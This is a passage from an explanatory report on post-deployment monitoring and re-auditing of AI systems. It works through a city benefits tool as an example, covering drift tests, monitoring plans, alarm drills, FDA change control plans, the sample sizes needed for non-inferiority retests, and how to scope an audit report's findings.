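A long period of good performance also delays the alarm. If only 5% of the first 200 summaries are faulty, the stake shrinks to about a millionth of its starting value. If the fault rate then jumps to 20%, the test needs about 380 checks to raise the alarm instead of 70. Farran's remedy is to divide the stake among many bets that start at different times, so that some of it is still intact when the fault rate rises.

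Farran's own test looks for a change in calibration. In simulations it detected changes about as often as the best existing methods, but much more slowly when the change affected only some kinds of case. It also raises no alarm about a model that has been badly calibrated from the start, so the city has to check the initial calibration separately. Each guarantee covers only one measure, so a city that monitors 20 measures should raise the alarm level from 20 to 400 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

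*Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods on streams of language-model evaluations. A standard test, repeated on a moving window without correcting for the repetition, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. An anytime-valid test raised them on about 3% and detected between 83% and 100% of real changes, depending on the kind of change. Another traditional method, tuned to limit false alarms, raised few but missed most cases of one subtle change. The paper also warns that when one language model grades another, the grader may be the one that drifted. If the city automates its checks of summaries, caseworkers should reread some letters themselves when marks suddenly fall.

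### Auditing as the monitoring of limits

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing in general as a statistical problem of this kind, which they call "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". An organisation would turn each requirement, such as fairness or safety, into a measurable limit. Auditors would continually estimate the risk that the live system breaks the limit, and someone would intervene when that risk became too high.

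The proposal suits requirements that people can already measure, and it acknowledges that they can't measure many others. Fairness has some agreed numerical standards, such as the 0.8 ratio in US hiring guidelines, while much work on AI safety assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. Even exact numbers may not settle a dispute. In the dispute over COMPAS, the same fairness-monitoring tool confirmed both sides' claims.

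Vadlamani and colleagues list further unsolved problems. Drift and missing outcomes weaken the estimates. Records of data and software are scattered across systems. When people and AI work together, it is hard to distinguish the system's behaviour from the users' intentions. Organisations also have to correct a live system quickly, often without time to retrain the model. Finally, the statistical guarantees of some of the methods they recommend depend on new cases being interchangeable with older ones, an assumption that drift breaks.

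### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, NIST published a report by Rao and colleagues (NIST AI 800-4) on what makes monitoring difficult in practice. They held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What the city might measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of errors that the tool still catches |
| Operational | Whether the payroll file arrived on time |
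| Human factors | Whether caseworkers understand the reason on the screen |
| Security | Attempts to manipulate scores |
| Compliance | Whether the city keeps logs for as long as the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether eligible households have stopped applying |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so the report suggests that researchers may have neglected them.

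Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, and were often unsure what to measure or how large a deviation should prompt a review. As with the benefits tool, drift is hard to detect, reliable answers to check against are scarce, and logs are spread across the infrastructure. Monitoring also costs money, needs skilled staff and can intrude on users' privacy. Organisations have little incentive to share information about incidents. One participant was unsure what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

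The report lists problems drawn mainly from invited experts and from papers found by expanding a small starting set. It doesn't measure how common each problem is or recommend methods. It also leaves open how often to monitor, who should do it and how monitoring relates to auditing. One workable arrangement for the benefits tool is for the city to monitor it and the auditor to check the monitoring.

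### A monitoring plan that an auditor could accept

Many organisations have no plan to monitor their AI systems after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had one.

For each measure, a plan should state the data source, the frequency, the alarm level, the owner and the first action. A plan for the benefits tool might contain these rows.

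| Measure | Data source | Frequency | Alarm level | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received but not scored | Web form and scoring logs | Daily | Any | IT duty manager | Send them to caseworkers |
| Applications without payroll records | Data-feed log | Weekly | Below 3.7% or above 8.3% | Data manager | Stop scoring them and contact the payroll office |
| Share of applications in each score band | Scoring log | Monthly | Any band five points from the test | Analyst | Find the cause and have 100 files checked |
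| Letter summaries that omit an important fact | 20 random summaries a week | After each check | Stake reaches 20 | Team leader | Caseworkers read the letters themselves |
| Upheld flags that were wrong | 200 random rechecks | Quarterly | Warning at 33%, stop at 40% | Head of benefits | At 33%, investigate; at 40%, stop holding payments |
| Gap in false flags between household types | Caseworkers' findings and random checks | Quarterly | Six points | Head of benefits | Review the threshold |
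| Households wrongly left without money | Complaints and payment records | Every case | Any | Incident manager | Pay the same day and look for similar cases |

The limits for missing payroll records come from a *control chart*, which marks the range that chance would normally produce:

usual share ± 3 × √[usual share × (1 − usual share) ÷ number of cases]

With a usual share of 6% and 1,000 applications a week, the range is 3.7% to 8.3%. A value below the range matters too, because it may mean someone's software has started filling the gaps with zeros. If one large employer often files late, the normal variation will be wider than the formula predicts, so the city should check the limits against past weeks.

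Other limits can't be set by formula because they depend on how much harm the city will accept, so an auditor should ask for the reasoning behind each one. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop levels, so that a small deviation prompts an investigation and a dangerous one leads to suspension. It advises against retraining automatically after every shift, since the cause may be a scanner or a workflow. For the benefits tool, the cause may be a file that arrived late.

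The owner column gives job titles, but the plan also needs a named person and a deputy for each. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, takes its title from the opposite situation, in which no one is clearly responsible. The owner must also have the authority to take the first action, such as pausing the tool, without first asking several managers.

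Statistics will miss some failures that a caseworker or an applicant notices at once, so the plan also needs a process for handling incidents. It should give staff and the public one place to report a problem, define which reports are urgent, and set a time limit for each step. It should also state who tells the software company and, where the law requires it, the authorities. When one household reports a wrongly stopped payment, the incident manager should look for other households affected by the same fault, since most people affected will not complain. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a process at the Mayo Clinic in which software sorts staff reports by severity, specialists look for the root cause, and the person who reported the problem hears when it is solved.

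### Testing that alarms lead to action

Cook and colleagues also give a rare account of what happened after alarms. Their team monitors 17 algorithms that process medical images, with more than 10,000 runs a week. Weekly runs fell to zero for two of them. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. Staff ran the algorithm by hand until the team corrected the routing rules. In the other, a change to the hospital's systems had disconnected the algorithm, and the team retired it because a similar one was available.

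A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, kept crashing. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare the images without its output, compared with 19 minutes with it. Individual reports showed no pattern, but an annual review traced the crashes to very large images from new scanners, and the team stopped sending those images to the algorithm. Simple counts of runs and crashes were enough to find all three faults. But the paper doesn't report how many alarms were false or how long each fault lasted, and run counts can't show whether an algorithm's answers are right.

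An auditor of the benefits tool can begin with the same kind of history, noting for each alarm in the past year when it went off, when the owner saw it, what the owner did and whether the measure returned to normal. "Closed, no action" can be a proper result if the record gives a reason. A small number of alarms supports only a modest conclusion. Even if the owners properly handled all 12 alarms in a random sample, the share of all alarms handled properly could still be below 80%.

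The alarm history lists only alarms that went off. To find alarms that should have gone off but didn't, the auditor recalculates a few measures from the raw logs and compares the results with the alarm levels. Suppose 9% of applications lacked payroll records in the second week of June, and this was above the alarm level. If nobody received an alarm, either the calculation of the measure or the delivery of the alarm failed. The auditor should also check, for each problem in the incident reports, whether monitoring could have revealed it earlier.

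A drill tests the whole process from alarm to response. With the agreement of one senior manager, the auditor feeds the monitoring software a copy of the data with the payroll records removed, while the live tool keeps using the real file. The auditor then measures how long it takes for the alarm to go off, the owner to respond and someone to be ready to stop scoring the affected applications. The auditor should halt the drill before anyone changes a real case. Running it on a Friday evening, or while the owner is on holiday, will show whether the deputy knows what to do.

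The auditor should also check how the alarm levels have changed over time. If the limit for missing records rose from 8.3% to 12% a week after three alarms, the city may have learned that the original limit was too low, or staff may have just wanted fewer alarms. The city should record the reason for the change, with evidence from the files behind those three alarms.

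## Deciding when a change requires new tests

After a drift alarm or a planned update, the city has to decide which of its old test results it can still rely on. Rerunning every test after every change would take thousands of hours of caseworkers' time, but if the city reran none, its results would only describe the system as it was before the change. The AI Act's rule on substantial modifications leaves out many changes that make old results less reliable, so the city can't use that rule alone to decide what to retest.

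### Classing a change by what it touches

For each change, the city can have one person record every part of the system it affects, list the earlier results that depended on those parts, and rerun the tests that produced them. A second person, who gains nothing from a quick release, should check the list.

| The change touches | Example | Old evidence it invalidates | Evidence that survives | Tests to rerun |
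|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.4 replaces 2.3 | All scores, error rates and group results; the choice of threshold | Correct answers for past applications | Full test on cases the developer has not used, then a new choice of threshold |
| Threshold | 0.7 becomes 0.6 | Numbers of flags and errors; staff workload | Individual scores | Recount from saved scores, overall and by group; planted cases at the new workload |
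| Data feed | Weekly payroll file replaces the monthly one | Scores that use payroll data | Correct answers; evidence about staff | Replay with both files; hand checks where results differ |
| Prompt | New instruction for summarising letters | Accuracy of the summaries | The scoring model's test, if it doesn't use the summaries | Letters for which caseworkers have listed the key facts |
| Interface | Screen shows the main reason for a flag | Share of false flags that caseworkers uphold | The model's error rates | Planted cases on the old and new screens |
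| Population | Yearly renewals | Error rates and share of correct flags | Checks that the software runs as recorded | Hand-checked samples of flagged and unflagged renewals |
| Purpose | Choosing people for fraud investigation | Nearly everything, as the test never recorded intent | The record of the configuration | A new test with new correct answers, if the city allows the use at all |

A change to one part of a system often affects other parts. If version 2.4 tends to give higher scores, the same threshold of 0.7 might flag 2,200 of every 10,000 applications instead of 1,700. That would change the caseworkers' workload, so the city would need to test their review again too.

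As a quick first check, the city can run the system on the 10,000 saved applications before and after the change. If every score is identical, the change probably does not affect applications of those kinds. But this check would not have detected the effect of the missing-value rule, because every saved application had a payroll record. The city should therefore add saved applications of any kind that the change could affect.

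Some changes, such as a fix for a security flaw, can't wait for a test. The city can release these changes immediately if it sets a date for the test and limits the consequences of a flag until then.

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers settle much of this in advance. A *predetermined change control plan* describes future changes to a device's AI and how the maker will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release each change the plan covers without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

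In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2024 edition, which this one replaced, sets out each part in detail.

The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, which may include retraining on new data or accepting images from another scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The description also states whether updates will be automatic and whether every hospital will get the same version.

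The *modification protocol* covers data, retraining, performance tests and release, including how users will learn of the change. A table links each change to its tests. The maker sets the pass marks in advance and compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails for a reason connected with the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

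The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

The guidance is not binding, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law.

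By the FDA's standards, the benefits tool's provider would have to expand its plan for quarterly retraining to specify where the new correct answers come from, who can see the test cases, and how caseworkers will hear about an update. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be.

Related US guidance is unfinished. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, and it aims to finalize it in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For devices based on generative AI, the FDA has only a discussion paper from August 2026, which suggests that makers could rerun benchmark tests after modifying a device (*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, 2026).

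### How often device makers use these plans

Few makers have adopted predetermined change control plans. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan.

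Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025 alone. Together, those 50 devices exceed the 43 that Dabek and colleagues counted over three years, so the studies can't all have counted the same things correctly. The radiology study found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices didn't match for 9 of 34 devices, which may explain part of the gap. All three studies found that most devices have no plan.

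Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans for changing models a possible "missed opportunity" and think unidentified barriers remain. But many makers may not need a plan, because they don't intend to change their models.

The public also sees little of the plans that exist. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the public summaries contained all four elements they looked for, including a list of changes and a plan for notifying users. In the radiology study, no public summary stated how much drift would trigger retraining. A hospital that relies on such a device may therefore not know when the maker would retrain it.

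### Working out the size of a retest

Suppose the provider offers version 2.4 of the benefits model, and the city will accept it if its sensitivity is less than five percentage points below the old version's 80%. The city needs a *non-inferiority test*. This starts from the assumption that the new version is at least five points worse, and the version passes only if the evidence rules that out. If the city tests each version on its own random sample, the number of faulty applications it needs per version is

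n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true sensitivities, both assumed to be 0.8, and d is the *margin*, 0.05. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a version that is exactly five points worse a 5% chance of passing, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives a version as good as the old one an 80% chance.

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 792

If 10% of applications are faulty, the city has to check about 7,900 to find 792 faulty ones. At 20 minutes each, this takes around 2,640 hours per version. For renewals, of which 2% are faulty, it would have to check 39,600 applications.

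The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that the reference answers are correct. It is sensitive to the guess that the two versions are equally good. If version 2.4 is one point worse, a difference the city would accept, its chance of passing falls from 80% to about 63%.

To apply the test, the city calculates the difference in sensitivity and subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get the lower limit. Suppose the old version catches 634 of 792 faulty applications. If the new one catches 626 of its 792, the difference is −1.0 points and the lower limit is −4.3, so it passes. If it catches 618, the lower limit is −5.4 and it fails, even though its measured sensitivity is only two points below the old version's.

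Testing both versions on the same applications is much cheaper. The result then depends only on the cases where they disagree:

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × share of faulty applications on which the versions disagree ÷ d²

If they disagree on 10% of faulty applications and neither is better overall, the city needs about 248 faulty applications, or roughly 2,500 labelled ones in total.

A real update shows the benefit of this design. Fibresolve software looks for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, in chest scans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the software's maker, tested a second version under an FDA plan (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.2 to +9.1 points.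 The interval stayed within the 10-point margin, so the new version passed. A sample this small was enough partly because the two versions agreed on 96.7% of the patients.

The margin was generous, however, because a 10-point fall from 41% would have meant missing about a quarter of the patients the first version finds. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test covers the change in the model but not later changes in patients or scanners.

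### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose the city tests each version on only 50 faulty applications, and the old one catches 40 and the new one 35. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the versions are equally good, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 7. A fall of 27 points would mean 270 more missed errors in every 10,000 applications.

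With 50 cases per version, an ordinary test would miss a true fall of 10 points about four times out of five. But a small sample makes a non-inferiority test harder for the new version to pass, so the provider has a reason to collect enough evidence.

The comparison also has to measure the right thing. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no answers. Their percentages imply that each version flagged 63 patients, and that the first was correct about 34 of them and the second about 37. If the test compared how often the versions flagged patients, equal totals would give a p-value of 1.00 even if every patient flagged by one version had been flagged incorrectly.

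### Small changes that add up

Suppose the share of errors the benefits model catches falls by two percentage points with each new version. In a large enough test that allows a loss of up to five points from the previous version, every version passes. After five releases, sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%, and the tool misses 300 errors in every 10,000 applications instead of 200. A comparison with the original version would have revealed a six-point loss at the third release. This is a good reason to compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one, as the FDA recommends.

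The effects of changes to different parts can also multiply. Suppose a new data feed raises the number of false flags by 10%, a slightly lower threshold raises it by another 10%, and busier caseworkers uphold 33% of false flags instead of 30%. Each change might look tolerable alone, but together they raise the number of wrongly upheld flags from 270 to 359 per 10,000 applications, an increase of a third.

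The city can guard against this by limiting the total change from the baseline, for example to 300 wrongly upheld flags. It should check that total after every release and, at least once a year, run the original and current configurations on the same recent applications. This requires keeping the original version working, or keeping its saved answers if a supplier controls the model.

Repeated attempts also need limits, because a version that is exactly five points worse has a 5% chance of passing one test. If the provider submits five such versions and each faces a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. An auditor should ask for the failed tests as well as the successful one. Reusing the same test cases is also risky, because developers gradually learn which versions do well on them. The city can replace some cases each year and keep others sealed for comparison.

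### Re-audits by calendar and by event

A yearly re-audit is easy to plan and enforce, and it can find changes that nobody recorded. But it may come late. If a fault appears at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average, and a city that processes 1,000 applications a week will have processed about 26,000 by then. If nothing has changed, much of the audit repeats old work.

Re-audits triggered by events are faster and can be narrower. Facchini wants audits tied to the events that change a model. This works for a dated event, such as a retirement notice, but nobody announced a change when Claude Fable 5.1's answers shifted under the same label. Gradual decline has no date either. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because it is not a reportable event. Drift alarms help, but they cover only what someone chose to measure. The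 people who decide whether an event counts may also want to avoid the work of a new audit.

The two methods should be combined mainly because they fail in different ways. A recorded change or an alarm should trigger tests of the evidence it affects, usually within days or weeks. A broader check should also run on a regular schedule to find anything that recorded changes and alarms did not reveal. It should include a new comparison of configurations, a trace of real decisions and random checks of unflagged applications.

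To choose the interval between audits, the city can estimate how much harm a hidden fault could do before the next audit and weigh that against the cost of an extra audit. The missing-value rule added about 216 false flags per 10,000 applications. If caseworkers upheld 30% of them, about six or seven households a week would wrongly lose money. In the worst case, the fault would affect about 340 households between yearly audits, or 170 between half-yearly ones.

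If event triggers cancel the whole audit after every update, a provider may put off useful fixes to keep its good result. To avoid this, auditors can cancel only the findings that the update affects and agree with the provider in advance on tests for routine changes. For example, a new screen for caseworkers would cancel the finding about human review but not the findings about the model's error rates.

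### What an audit report should state

The report should let readers decide whether a finding applies to the system they are considering. For the benefits tool, it might contain these entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Benefits tool, model version 2.3 with its checksum, including the data feed, caseworkers' review and payment rules |
| Configuration | Threshold 0.7; weekly payroll file; caseworker checks applications without payroll records; full settings attached |
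| Dates | Applications from June to August; settings read on 12 September; report signed on 30 September |
| Uses covered | Selecting new applications with payroll records for a caseworker to check |
| Uses excluded | Renewals; applications without payroll records; fraud investigation |
| Evidence not seen | The software company's code for preparing inputs; logs from before March |
| Events that end validity | A new model or threshold; a changed data feed or form question; a stop alarm; a new use |
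| Latest expiry | 30 September next year |

The auditor should also keep the test cases, prompts and scoring rules. Facchini could show that the prompts used a year apart were identical only because the original files had survived. Without them, a later auditor can't tell a change in the system from a change in the test.

An expiry condition is useful only if someone acts on it, so the report should name the person at the city who will watch for these events and notify everyone who relies on the findings. The fixed expiry date still applies if that person misses an event.

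The summary "The audit found the benefits tool accurate, fair and safe to use" would be too broad. It doesn't specify a measure of accuracy or fairness, and readers could apply it to renewals, fraud investigations or next year's version. For example, the fraud team could quote it to defend a use that nobody tested.

A well-scoped finding might read: "From June to August, version 2.3 at a threshold of 0.7 flagged about 80% of faulty new applications that had payroll records (95% interval: 70% to 88%). About 47% of its flags were correct. We tested no renewals and reached no finding on whether the tool can identify fraud." A councillor can see from this that caseworkers still need to check every flag, and a later auditor can try to reproduce the figures.

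Busy readers may skip a long list of exclusions and remember only that the tool passed. The auditor should therefore put the most important limit in the same sentence or paragraph as the result. If the exclusions cover most of what the city does with the tool, the auditor should state in the first line of the report that the audit does not support the tool's main uses.
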